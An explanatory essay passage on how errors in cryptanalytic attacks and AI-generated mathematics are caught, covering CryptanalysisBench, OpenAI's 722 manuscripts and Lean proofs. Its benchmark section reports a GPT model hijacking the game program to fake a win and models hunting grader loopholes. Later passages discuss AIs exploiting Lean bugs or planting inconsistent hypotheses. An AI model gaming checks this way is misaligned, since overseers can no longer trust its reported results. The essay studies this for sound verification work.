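Some errors change only how much data, time or memory an attack needs and leave the attack itself intact. In 2014, *Scrutinizing and Improving Impossible Differential Attacks*, by Christina Boura, María Naya-Plasencia and Valentin Suder, re-examined published examples of one common type of attack and reported mistakes in many of them. Some were small calculation errors that could be corrected, but others were fatal. For instance, some attacks needed more encrypted messages than the cipher can produce. A cipher with 64-bit blocks has only 2^64 different inputs, so an attack that needs 2^65 of them is impossible, and checking this takes a minute. The paper also gives general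 formulas for the data, time and memory these attacks need, so that later researchers wouldn't have to start from scratch each time.

In an impossible differential attack, the attacker eliminates candidate keys that would have produced something the cipher can never do, then tries the keys that are left. The amount of work in the last stage depends very strongly on the amount of data. *New Representations of the AES Key Schedule* (Leurent and Pernot, Eurocrypt 2021) describes a version of the attack on seven-round AES-128 that uses 2^106.1 chosen plaintexts. By the paper's formula, about one candidate in 800 trillion survives the elimination. With 10% less data, about 30 times as many would survive. A small error early in the calculation can therefore cause a large error in the final figure.

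The same paper corrects one such figure in a note under its table of attacks. *Making the Impossible Possible* (2018) had given the time for one seven-round attack as 2^106.88, but the correct figure is 2^113, about 70 times higher. Boura, Naya-Plasencia and Suder wrote the 2018 paper with Virginie Lallemand. They had audited other people's figures and were experts in this type of attack, but they and their reviewers missed the error, which stayed in the literature for about three years.

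The error also affected which attack counted as the best of its type. Leurent and Pernot's new attack has a time complexity of 2^110.9, which makes it about four times faster than the earlier attack under the corrected figure. Under the uncorrected figure, it would have looked 16 times slower, and other researchers might have dismissed a real improvement.

By this standard, the defect in one version of Mythos Preview's fingerprint was an ordinary mistake. It would have made the attack about 30 times slower, but Nasr and Carlini caught it before publishing.

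Leurent and Pernot also overturned a claim that a scheme was secure. The designers of mixFeed, which encrypts messages and detects tampering, had published a security proof. The scheme changes its key for every block of a message, and the proof assumed that the sequence of keys almost never repeats early. Under that assumption, the probability of a repeat within about 14 billion blocks is at most one in 1.3 billion, but the true probability is 44%. An attacker can forge a message whenever the sequence repeats early enough. Leurent and Pernot tested this attack on the designers' own software with messages of about 220 gigabytes, and it worked in 41 of 100 attempts. The flaw was in the assumption, so checking each step of the proof, by hand or with a program such as Lean, would not have exposed it.

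The evidence against mixFeed also contained an error. Mustafa Khairallah, who first noticed the repeating keys, reported that they repeat after 1,133,759,136 steps, but the correct number is 14,018,661,024. The difference is exactly three times 2^32, which suggests that the program kept only the lowest 32 bits of the count. Khairallah was still right that the keys repeat, but anyone who relied on the smaller number would have expected the forgery to need much less data than it does.

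### Which check caught which fault

| Claim | Fault | Check that exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSL might break AES | The method never used the S-box equations, and the count included duplicates | Rewriting the method precisely and recounting | 3 years 8 months |
| Schnorr's method breaks RSA | Relations become too rare as numbers grow | Running the search at several sizes | At most 11 weeks |
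| Chen's algorithm solves a lattice problem | One invalid step | Expert reading | 8 days |
| An attack on seven-round AES takes 2^106.88 | Wrong cost | Recalculation by researchers improving the attack | About 3 years |

Nobody had to run a full attack to find any of these faults. Each check would probably have missed some of the other faults, though. Outsiders who had only read Schnorr's preprint argued about what it meant, but running a short program gave a clear answer. No such experiment was available for Chen's algorithm. Planted-key tests would not have exposed the wrong AES figure, because an attack that is 70 times slower than stated still recovers the right key.

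Wrong estimates of the resources an attack needs seem to last longest, because few people have a reason to recalculate them for an attack that nobody will run. A false claim to have broken RSA, by contrast, attracts readers within hours. The error in the seven-round figure came to light when two researchers needed the figure to compare with their own. AI systems can now produce such estimates much faster than people need them, so errors could easily build up unless someone deliberately checks for them.

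A claimant's reputation also seems to be weak evidence that a result is correct. Schnorr was a distinguished mathematician with a well-known signature scheme named after him, Boura and colleagues were the leading experts on the calculation they got wrong, and Chen was a specialist in lattice problems. A reader who trusted any of them on reputation alone would have accepted a false result, so saying that AI systems' results need checking too is hardly a special criticism of them.

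### When a small test misleads

A method can succeed on a small system and fail on a large one because it relies on an event that becomes rare as the system grows. At 10 bits, Schnorr's method found relations in more than a third of trials, mainly because most small numbers are products of small primes. Trial division also factors any 10-bit number almost instantly, since it only has to try the 11 primes up to 31.

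In other cases an assumption holds at first and then fails. XSL needed the number of independent equations to grow as fast as the number of unknowns. In the early simulations that Courtois and Pieprzyk mention, it did so for many rounds before the attack failed. A tester who had stopped a few rounds earlier would have reported complete success. Courtois and Pieprzyk took the failure to mean that P would have to grow slowly with the number of rounds, but even a slow increase was enough to ruin the attack, because each step in P adds so much work.

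A small cipher can also lack the mixing that makes the full one strong. A cipher with one cell has nothing to mix, so trying an attack on it doesn't test the attack against the mixing that protects AES. When Cid and colleagues went from two 4-bit cells to four in a one-round cipher, the time to solve the equations with the same software rose from about 1 second to 444 seconds.

Small tests can also make a good method look bad. Cid and colleagues tried splitting a cipher in the middle, solving the equations for each half and combining the results. They compared two ways of solving the halves. Eliminating unneeded unknowns first was faster on the smaller cipher, which had ten rounds and one 4-bit cell. On a larger cipher with four rounds and two cells, that approach took 3,404 seconds, while the alternative took 2,068.

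The same thing happened with the choice of equations. The researchers could write each cipher as equations between single bits or between whole cells. With one 4-bit cell and ten rounds, the bit equations took 74 seconds and the cell equations took 340. With one 8-bit cell and two rounds, the bit equations took 118 seconds and the cell equations took 44. AES has 8-bit cells, so the 4-bit test would have led to the wrong choice. Software can also distort such comparisons, since the program they used was optimised for equations between bits.

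Small tests can also undervalue a method because some of its preparation takes just as long however small the test is. On the toy AES of 2026, for example, the new attack's longer preparation took more time than its faster search saved when there was only one key to recover.

Testing several sizes is therefore much more informative than testing one, provided that the tester changes one feature at a time and predicts each result beforehand. Two sizes are seldom enough to establish a trend. In the tests by Cid and colleagues, a cipher with one 4-bit cell took 57 seconds to solve with seven rounds, 44 seconds with eight, and 219 seconds with nine. Someone who had timed only the first two versions would have concluded that extra rounds make the cipher easier to break.

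## Attacks that a program can check

Researchers can avoid most of these errors by accepting only attacks that a program can run and score. Two projects from the summer of 2026 take this approach. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, including Nasr and Carlini, 2026) contains 191 tests of how well AI models break cryptographic schemes. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents search published schemes for flaws and must back each finding with data that anyone can check.

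### How CryptanalysisBench grades an attack

Most of the schemes come from four NIST contests. Tier 1 has 49 schemes with practical published attacks. Tier 2 has 142 schemes. Fluri and colleagues found no practical attack on these, except for four whose known attack is too slow for Tier 1. A third tier, the challenge set, reuses seven of the Tier 2 ciphers, each cut to the largest number of rounds that anyone has attacked on paper (seven for AES).

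Each task is a security game, a contest with exact rules between an attacker and a program that holds a secret. In some games the attacker must recover a key or forge a message, and in others it must tell which of two messages the program encrypted. The AI agent gets the scheme's source code and has two hours to submit a program that wins one game without help. The grader then runs that program against fresh secrets for up to two more hours.

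Random guessing wins the two-message game half the time, so the grader plays it 20 times and requires 17 wins. A guesser would pass about 0.13% of the time. Five models each tried about 600 versions of the schemes twice, for a total of about 6,000 attempts. If every attempt had been a guess at this game, about eight would have passed. The real number of lucky passes should be much lower, because guessing has almost no chance of winning most of the other games.

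The same rule rejects some real attacks. A program that picks the right message 75% of the time would fail the test in about 77% of cases, although cryptographers would call a scheme broken if any attack on it were right that often.

Fluri and colleagues also tried to stop agents from cheating. They kept the secrets in a separate container that answered only the queries the game allows. The grader checked that the attack program hadn't started a new game. The researchers allowed agents to go online to install software but not to look up the scheme, and searched the logs afterwards for violations.

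These safeguards were not always enough. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that runs the game and set up a fake one that reported a win, and the grader accepted it. In the published version, when attacking full-strength schemes, most models still spent their leftover time looking for loopholes in the test software, and GPT-5.5 sent hundreds of scripted sessions per attempt. Fluri and colleagues say that the software has no such loopholes.

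### What the winning attacks broke

| Model | Tier 1 schemes broken (of 49) | Tier 2 schemes broken in at least one version (of 142) | Tier 2 schemes broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |

An attack can win its game fairly without exposing a flaw in the scheme's design, because the agent attacks a particular piece of software. The grader doesn't check whether a win comes from the design or the software, so Fluri and colleagues read the records of the models' work and sorted the wins by cause. Between them, the models broke 14 schemes at full strength. Ten of these had bugs in the reference software, two had specifications that left out something important, and only two had a flaw in the design. Counting only design flaws, Mythos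 5 broke two schemes, Sonnet 5 broke one, and the other three models broke none.

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 separately found the same way to recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a scheme that encrypts messages and detects tampering. Mythos 5 also recovered keys from KINDI, whose designers had published a proof that it resists this kind of attack. One lemma in the proof is false. Reviewers could have argued about that lemma for some time, but a recovered key left little doubt that the attack works. As far as the researchers know, the flaws in both designs were new.

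The sorting isn't final either. In November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax reported that an unreleased model had broken the designs of Blender and LOCKER, two schemes that had been broken only through software bugs in July. For LOCKER, it patched the bugs first. An agent that can win easily by using a bug probably has little reason to keep looking, so when only a bug has been found, it may be that nobody has looked for deeper flaws.

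In Tier 1, about 78% of each model's wins exploited the design. But every Tier 1 attack is public, so a model may have reproduced it from training data. As a control, Fluri and colleagues used the signature scheme AIMer, because a strong attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. They varied the number of public settings under which an agent could query one secret. The published attack works with 11 settings. No model won with 15 or fewer, and none reproduced the published method, which suggests that the wins with more settings came from the models' own analysis.

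The AIMer results also show that a loss means little. Mythos 5 won with 25 settings and with 150, but lost when there was no limit, even though it could have ignored the extra settings. With 16 hours per task instead of two, it won 57 Tier 2 tasks that it had lost before and lost 12 that it had won. In about 49 of the 57, the shorter run had already located the weakness. Some runs recovered a key or found a valid collision, but the grader recorded them as failures because the agent never turned the result into a finished program.

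### Whether a scaled-down break says anything about the full scheme

Each Tier 2 scheme also comes in easy, medium and hard versions. For ciphers with an established way to weaken them, Fluri and colleagues cut the number of rounds, leaving AES with 4, 5 or 6. For the other schemes, they gave Claude Opus 4.8 the specification and asked for settings that would take 2^30 to 2^40, 2^40 to 2^60 and 2^60 to 2^80 operations to break.

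They describe this process as brittle. Security often drops suddenly instead of gradually. The best attacks on AES take roughly 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven, so no number of rounds gives a medium or hard version in the intended sense. With other schemes, the weakening introduced faults. In one hash function (a function that turns a message into a short fingerprint), the shortened version never read the last part of the message. Eight or nine of each model's wins came from faults like this.

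A hard version is supposed to need 2^60 operations, but eight processor cores at three billion cycles a second get through only about 2^47 cycles in two hours. So any win on a hard version means that the version was weaker than intended, either because the model found a much better attack or because the settings were wrong. Mythos 5 won about 24 hard versions, and only about eight of those wins were cryptanalysis. The other models managed roughly one each.

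Fluri and colleagues don't expect attacks on the weakened versions to work on the full schemes, since the attacks exploit the weakening. They treat these tasks as hard problems for testing models. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, are much more optimistic. Their agents must first break a reduced version within a fixed computing budget. The researchers argue that a successful break shows the model has counted correctly and makes the theory for more rounds "trustworthy".

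Their method has produced solid results on reduced versions. One is a collision (two messages with the same fingerprint) for a six-round version of Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 standard. It solves a public challenge that had been open for 15 years, and a short program confirms it in milliseconds. The collision proves the claim about six rounds. It is also decent evidence that the agents read the specification correctly, a step where many paper attacks go wrong.

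But a successful attack on fewer rounds is weaker evidence about the next round than Liu and colleagues suggest. With AES, going from six rounds to seven multiplies the work of the best known attack by about 2^60, and a successful six-round run would show no sign of that increase.

### Witnesses and controls

Naskrecki's agents look for flaws in published papers, without a purpose-built game to win. For each candidate flaw, they have to return an exact witness (a specific piece of data that exhibits the flaw), a control (a comparison case in which the same test should give the opposite answer), the code and a record of the runs.

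The simplest example involves a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope. Someone commits to a message now and reveals it later, and must not be able to reveal a different one. *AI grinding*, a blog post about the work by Naskrecki's co-author Olejnik, describes a scheme whose verification rule allows a multiplier of zero. The equation to be checked then becomes 0 = 0, so any message passes.

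A witness for this flaw consists of one commitment and two different messages that the official check accepts for that commitment. A suitable control is a wrong message with a nonzero multiplier, which the check should reject. If the check accepted that too, the tester's program might be accepting everything, and the witness would not be evidence of a flaw in the scheme.

A researcher then decides whether the evidence establishes a break, a defect or a gap in coverage, where the scheme guarantees less than readers would assume. Naskrecki reports that eight published constructions fail at their stated settings or claims. Two other findings are defects, which expose faults in an assumption or in the counting behind a security claim but don't break the whole scheme. For three more targets, the agents found no attacks, only gaps in coverage.

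This step needs judgement because a witness proves only the specific case it shows. Olejnik describes a flaw that the agents' workflow found in a paper on computing with encrypted data on the day the paper was published in August 2026. For a family of settings that the paper allows, the random noise that should hide the secret disappears. A program can confirm this for any one setting, but somebody still has to decide whether the paper's security claim covers those settings and whether anyone would sensibly choose them.

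Olejnik writes that most of the AI's ideas fail, but gives no number. This omission is much less serious here than it would be for statistical evidence, where anyone who runs enough tests will eventually get a lucky result. Two messages with the same fingerprint are a collision no matter how many attempts failed before them.

### The cost of accepting only what is easy to check

Liu and colleagues say that models relying only on written derivations routinely miscount, which leaves people to audit dozens of pages of algebra. A quick test is worth running first because it removes most of the bad ideas before they reach a specialist.

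Requiring attacks to run within the grader's limit also excludes good ones. CryptanalysisBench includes seven-round AES, but Mythos Preview's attack on it would score zero, and so would an attack a million times faster. Even the HAWK-256 key recovery took about 355 core-hours, roughly 22 times the grader's usual limit. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that they can measure progress only on efficient attacks. They suggest writing the security games in a proof language, so that an agent could win by proving that an attack works instead of running it.

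Impractical attacks matter because they give people time to react. HAWK's designers withdrew it while no one could yet break it at its standard sizes. Under a policy of waiting until someone recovered a key at those sizes, the scheme would have stayed in the contest.

Failed searches also get no credit, because no witness can show that an attack doesn't exist. Aumasson suggests that the most significant part of Anthropic's AES work may be that Mythos Preview found no stronger attack. The AIMer results show that a failed search is weak evidence of security, but designers and standards bodies rely on years of failed searches when they decide which ciphers to trust.

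Checking attacks by program can also miss flaws in security proofs. The KINDI error came to light because it led to a working attack, but a proof can be wrong even if nobody can break the scheme. Zhou (2026), in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?*, points out that software flaws often cause a crash, whereas judging a proof takes expert reasoning about its assumptions and probability bounds. Zhou's auditing system therefore grades its findings against written rules, which experts revise when they find a case the rules don't cover. This is slower than running a script, and the grades depend on the experts' judgement.

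As a result, research will probably drift towards whatever is easy to check. Developers want problems that can be graded automatically because they can train and rank models on them, and companies want results they can demonstrate. MiniMax says that derivations and complexity estimates "aren't enough" and that a model has to produce code that carries out the attack. Liu and colleagues tell their agents to find attacks that can run on the computers available. Both rules make the published results more reliable, but they also determine which questions the agents work on.

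An agent that gets credit only for attacks it can run has no reason to work on questions that still depend on estimates, such as how hard it is to recover a key from seven-round AES. Liu and colleagues report a collision for seven-round AES-128 used as a hash function, which takes 9.17 seconds to find on a laptop. But a hash function has no secret key, so this is a different problem from the one Nasr and Carlini studied, and the collision is little evidence of how hard key recovery is for the same seven rounds.

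## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts, and what sampling and formal proof can confirm

A program can confirm a recovered key in a fraction of a second, but a mathematical proof usually produces nothing to test. A claim about every whole number, or every surface of a certain type, rests on an argument that somebody has to read, or rewrite in a language that a computer can check. OpenAI released so many arguments on 6 October 2026 that five weeks later nobody had read or rewritten a large part of them.

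Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts with progress on 372 problems, all from an unreleased OpenAI model. Some of the problems are famous. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the parts closest to computer science, lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. It also lists a proof that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours.

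About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI promises in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formalizations as it obtains them. According to the notes accompanying the files, "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

The 372 problems are also a selection, since OpenAI had given the model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Something had to separate the successes from the failures, and even a very good filter lets some failures through when there are so many. If the model really solved 335 problems and the filter wrongly passed 1% of the other 3,665, about 37 of the 372 published results, or one in ten, would be wrong.

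### The sign error

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. One of the three concerns a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, and is dated 18 September. OpenAI had apparently held it for more than two weeks before the release without noticing the error.

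None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The changes included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and fixing an outdated citation. A company spokesperson described an iterative process in which OpenAI corrects the errors it can and withdraws papers it can't repair.

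On 12 November Xena still counted only three withdrawals, or 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts. How many errors this implies depends on how many manuscripts people have read carefully. Three withdrawals would be excellent news if they had read all 722, but would suggest about 30 bad papers in the whole collection if they had read only 70. Nobody has published a count of how many have been read carefully, so the number of withdrawals is only a lower limit on the number of errors.

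### What a random sample can find

A spot check gives a better estimate because the checkers know how many papers they looked at. If a share p of the results is wrong, each random check has probability 1 − p of picking a correct one, so n checks find at least one wrong result with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 14 of the 722 manuscripts were wrong, or about 2%, a random sample of 30 would miss all 14 about 55% of the time. (These 14 errors are hypothetical and unrelated to the 14 manuscripts that OpenAI revised.) Reading 30 research papers properly is a lot of work, and reviewers would still have a slightly less than even chance of finding an error.

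| Papers checked | Chance of finding an error if 3 are wrong | If 14 are wrong | If 50 are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12% | 45% | 89% |
| 100 | 36% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 200 | 62% | 99% | Over 99% |

The table's figures are exact for samples that never include the same paper twice, so they differ slightly from the formula's. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 14, the checkers would need to read 138 papers, nearly a fifth of the collection.

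Finding no errors in a small sample also doesn't show that errors are rare. If 67 of the 722 papers were wrong, more than 9%, a random sample of 30 would still contain no wrong papers about one time in 20. A team that found nothing wrong in 30 papers could reasonably say only that most of the collection is sound.

These figures assume that checkers notice the error in every bad paper they read. If they notice it only half the time, the 45% chance for a sample of 30 falls to about 25%. The lower figure is probably more realistic, because a sign error deep in a long calculation is easy to miss.

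Checkers can improve their odds of finding a bad paper by choosing where to sample. About 400 of the manuscripts have no Lean code. If all 14 bad papers were in that group, 30 random checks there would find at least one 67% of the time, compared with 45% for 30 checks across the whole collection. This only works if the papers with Lean code are less likely to be bad, and for some of them the code covers only part of the result.

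The papers are also related. There are about two for each problem, and some build on others, which is how one wrong sign invalidated three papers. Suppose checkers picked 15 problems at random and read everything on them, about 30 papers. They would have a 56% chance of missing every error if the 14 bad papers were spread over 14 problems, but an 81% chance if those papers all belonged to five problems. But once someone finds a faulty construction, it is fairly easy to look up which other papers use it.

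### One fatal step in a long argument

A wrong paper in a collection leaves most of the others standing. In a single proof, one wrong step can invalidate everything that follows.

If one step in a 1,000-step proof is fatally wrong, checking 100 random steps finds the error 10% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it requires checking 950 steps, which saves little work over checking them all. Scoring the proof by its share of correct steps would give it 99.9%, even though the error invalidates it.

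Real checkers also choose which steps to check rather than sampling at random. They read the introduction, the main construction and the steps they know how to judge, and they tend to skim long calculations. If a proof had 1,000 steps and a 90% chance that its one error was in the 100 dense ones, a reader who sampled 100 of the other 900 would find the error only about 1% of the time. Checking the 100 dense steps instead would find it 90% of the time, though it would surely take longer.

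Errors tend to survive in places like this. In the seven-round AES attack, the weak fingerprint belonged to a version used only to handle an exception. The security proof of mixFeed failed in an assumption, not in the steps a reader would naturally check. Training can make the problem worse for AI systems, because the errors that survive it are mostly in places the grader doesn't check. Debate is meant to address this by having an opponent choose which step to check, instead of picking one at random.

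### What Lean checks

A formal proof removes the need to sample steps because the computer checks all of them. If a wrong sign breaks the argument, the computer will reject the proof, however long it is and wherever the error occurs.

There can be a great deal to check. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude began a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Anthropic (2026) reports that the result contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take a person about five months.

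Lean checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one the paper claims. Xena illustrates this with a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the definition because it is a meaningful statement, even though it isn't Fermat's Last Theorem.

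This mistake would do little harm, because Lean would reject any proof of the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone accidentally stated the theorem only for n = 3, Lean would accept a correct proof of that case, and a careless reader might credit the author with proving the whole theorem.

### When the statement is thousands of lines long

Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two to state, so a mathematician who knows Lean can check the statement quickly. Other theorems use concepts that Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed mathematics library, doesn't yet contain, so somebody has to define them first. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

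Axiom, an AI company, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the regular patterns. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

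The author writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's program proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If the definitions accidentally left one group off the list, the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and no proof could exist unless Lean itself had a fault. But a successful proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose and lets extra groups onto the list, because that would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove.

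Reading 5,600 lines of definitions, about 2% of the code behind the statement, is still far less work than reading the proof. Unlike the steps of a proof, definitions can often be checked against known examples, such as whether a defined group has the right number of elements. These tests don't settle everything, but a loose definition would probably fail some of them.

### Code that proves something else

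Xena counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that come with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem.

One example is a paper that claims an unrestricted proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, which the author calls an impressive achievement in its own right. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main result, and the author's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete. Even so, someone who saw only that the paper had Lean code could easily conclude that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

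The author sees no reason to expect the other theorems to fail these tests, but as of 12 November nobody had run them systematically. Readers have even less evidence for judging the papers without Lean code.

A checker could remove this confusion with little effort if each paper showed the formal statement next to the informal one and listed which of its numbered results the code covers. Comparing the two statements takes expertise, but for most theorems much less than reading the proof does.

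### The error rate for Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports how many of an AI system's answers experts judged wrong, and how many were correct but did not address the intended question. The system, based on Gemini, attempted 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in a public database. An automated check reduced the answers to 212 candidates, and the experts could clearly grade 200 of these.

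| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

All 200 answers had already passed the automated check, so the check let through about ten flawed answers for every one that really addressed the problem. At this error rate, even a spot check of three random answers would include at least one flawed answer 97% of the time.

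Lean would have accepted formal versions of the 50 answers in the middle row if they used the same reading of the problem. Some Erdős problems are short and loosely worded, and a literal reading can make them trivial. Only somebody who knows why mathematicians care about a problem can tell that a correct answer misses the point. Requiring formal proofs could have removed the 137 flawed answers, but on its own it would have left 63 answers, most of which missed the point.

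The system's 68.5% describes what passed one automated filter in December 2025, ten months before OpenAI's release. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the two sets of problems differ, so the figure does not apply to the 722 manuscripts.

### Assumptions, and faults in the checker

A Lean theorem can also be misleading because of its axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Nearly all Lean mathematics uses a few standard axioms, and Anthropic reports that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs only three. But an author can add others, for example to stand in for an earlier result that would take too long to formalise.

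In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) accepted that adding axioms may sometimes be reasonable, but argued that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". A false axiom may let Lean prove any statement.

Ordinary conditions can have the same effect. For example, a theorem might assume a number greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it is true but useless. Rute warns that an AI system could make a proof look convincing by placing inconsistent conditions before the theorem, though such cases had been rare up to then. The contradiction would be much harder to spot in a real theorem with a dozen technical conditions. The best simple test is to ask for an example that meets all the conditions.

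The Lean theorem for the AES attack had consistent assumptions, but one of them was that the lists are random, which nobody has proved for AES. A formal proof makes doubtful assumptions like this one explicit, but it doesn't prove them.

Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short proof of the theorem that Lean accepted because of a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1, which Lean's developers have since fixed. A proof written in good faith would be very unlikely to depend on such a bug. But training that rewards an AI system whenever Lean accepts a proof also rewards exploiting one. Models attacking the CryptanalysisBench software similarly looked for loopholes when they couldn't break a scheme.

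The usual protection is to run the proof through a second, separately written program, since a trick that works on one may fail on the other. Anthropic used two external checkers for its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It also asked Xena's author to look at the code, but the author's machine soon ran out of memory, and the author declined to comment on the proof until it had compiled. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. Few mathematicians own such a computer, so most people who might want to check a proof can be unable to do so, even when the check needs no mathematical insight.

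### Methods that need a quantum computer

In cryptography, formal proof would be most useful for methods that nobody can test by experiment. Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November 2026 concern a method that needs a quantum computer, and Yilei Chen's withdrawn 2024 algorithm also needed one.

For a result of this kind, a reader should first look for the exact problem in the formal statement. Lattice problems have settings, such as the dimension and the size of the random errors, and a method can be fast for some settings and useless for others. Checking Chen's proof in Lean could have exposed the faulty step, but a reader could still have missed that the algorithm didn't cover the settings used in practice.

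The statement should also include a limit on the number of operations the method needs. Proving that a method gives the right answer is much easier than proving that it does so within such a limit. A proof of correctness alone would not show that a method threatens any cipher, because trying every possible key also gives the right answer eventually. If the statement includes a limit, the reader needs to know what counts as one operation and whether the count includes the extra work of controlling a quantum computer's errors, which can multiply the total many times over.

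Finally, many quantum algorithms succeed only some of the time. A method that succeeds once in a thousand runs may still be a serious attack, because an attacker can repeat it, but one that succeeds once in 2^100 runs isn't. The formal statement has to give the probability of success, and it should not have a heuristic assumption hidden among its conditions. Specialists in quantum algorithms and lattices would need to check all of these points, and few people know both fields well.

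### Too few readers

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. No researcher can personally verify every result, so mathematicians rely on each other's reading. AI has made this bottleneck much worse because it speeds up writing papers far more than reading them.

OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful chatbot service. For 372 results, that is about 1,100 hours. A specialist who needed a 40-hour week to check each manuscript would take 722 weeks, or nearly 14 years, to check them all. The 40-hour figure is a guess and is probably too low for the hardest papers, since checking the AES attack took two people hundreds of hours.

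The papers are also harder to read than they need to be. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who found most of them, and perhaps all, difficult even for experts. The commentator adds that someone got a clearer version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude for one, and wonders why OpenAI hadn't done this itself. A clearer version would save reviewers time. But a model that rewrites a proof can introduce a new error or hide an old one, so readers should check the new version against the formal proof where there is one.

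Other AI-assisted papers compete for the same reviewers. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase in four months.

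One group of professional mathematicians objected to the release on principle. According to 金融界, the group said that mathematicians had not asked for the work and called the publication of more than 700 documents at once a display of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, shared the statement. The complaint about labour has some force, because OpenAI gets credit for the results that survive checking, while people it doesn't employ do most of the work of finding the ones that fail. The company has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results, which may pay for some of that work.

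Benchmark designers have dealt with the shortage of reviewers by choosing problems that don't need them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, limited to those where a program can verify a proposed solution. This rule is sensible for a benchmark, but it would exclude much of mathematics, just as the limits of CryptanalysisBench exclude impractical attacks.

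### Looking real and being real

Matthew Green remarked that models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. This reasonably describes the Erdős answers from December 2025, but it fits OpenAI's release less well. For about 250 of the theorems with Lean code, the code at least states the main result, and a system that mostly produced convincing fakes could not have supplied working proofs of so many. Green's warning is still a good reason to be careful with the 400 or so manuscripts that have no Lean code, because readers can judge those only by their text.

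People often respond to this worry by asking for proofs that a machine can check. When the HAWK attack came out, Markku-Juhani Saarinen asked for either such a proof or a working demonstration. The commentator whom theHigherGeometer quotes is more cautious, saying that Lean "has a good track record BUT we are in uncharted territory here". He expects people to find more bugs in Lean, get better at formalizing theorems in it, and eventually read, understand and, if necessary, fix the proofs themselves. He says several times that all of this will take time.

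Some of Lean's most experienced users also want to slow down. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They write that a poorly done effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do "lasting damage". A slightly wrong definition in a shared library could do such damage, because every later theorem that uses it inherits the mistake and Lean will accept them all.

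A specialist with a free afternoon could probably help most with the 722 manuscripts by comparing one formal statement with the paper it came from. This would settle more than spending the afternoon checking a few random steps of an unformalised proof. The papers without Lean code will need either a full reading or a formal proof, and OpenAI is in a much better position than anyone else to supply the formal proofs.

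## Debate, in which a judge checks one disputed step

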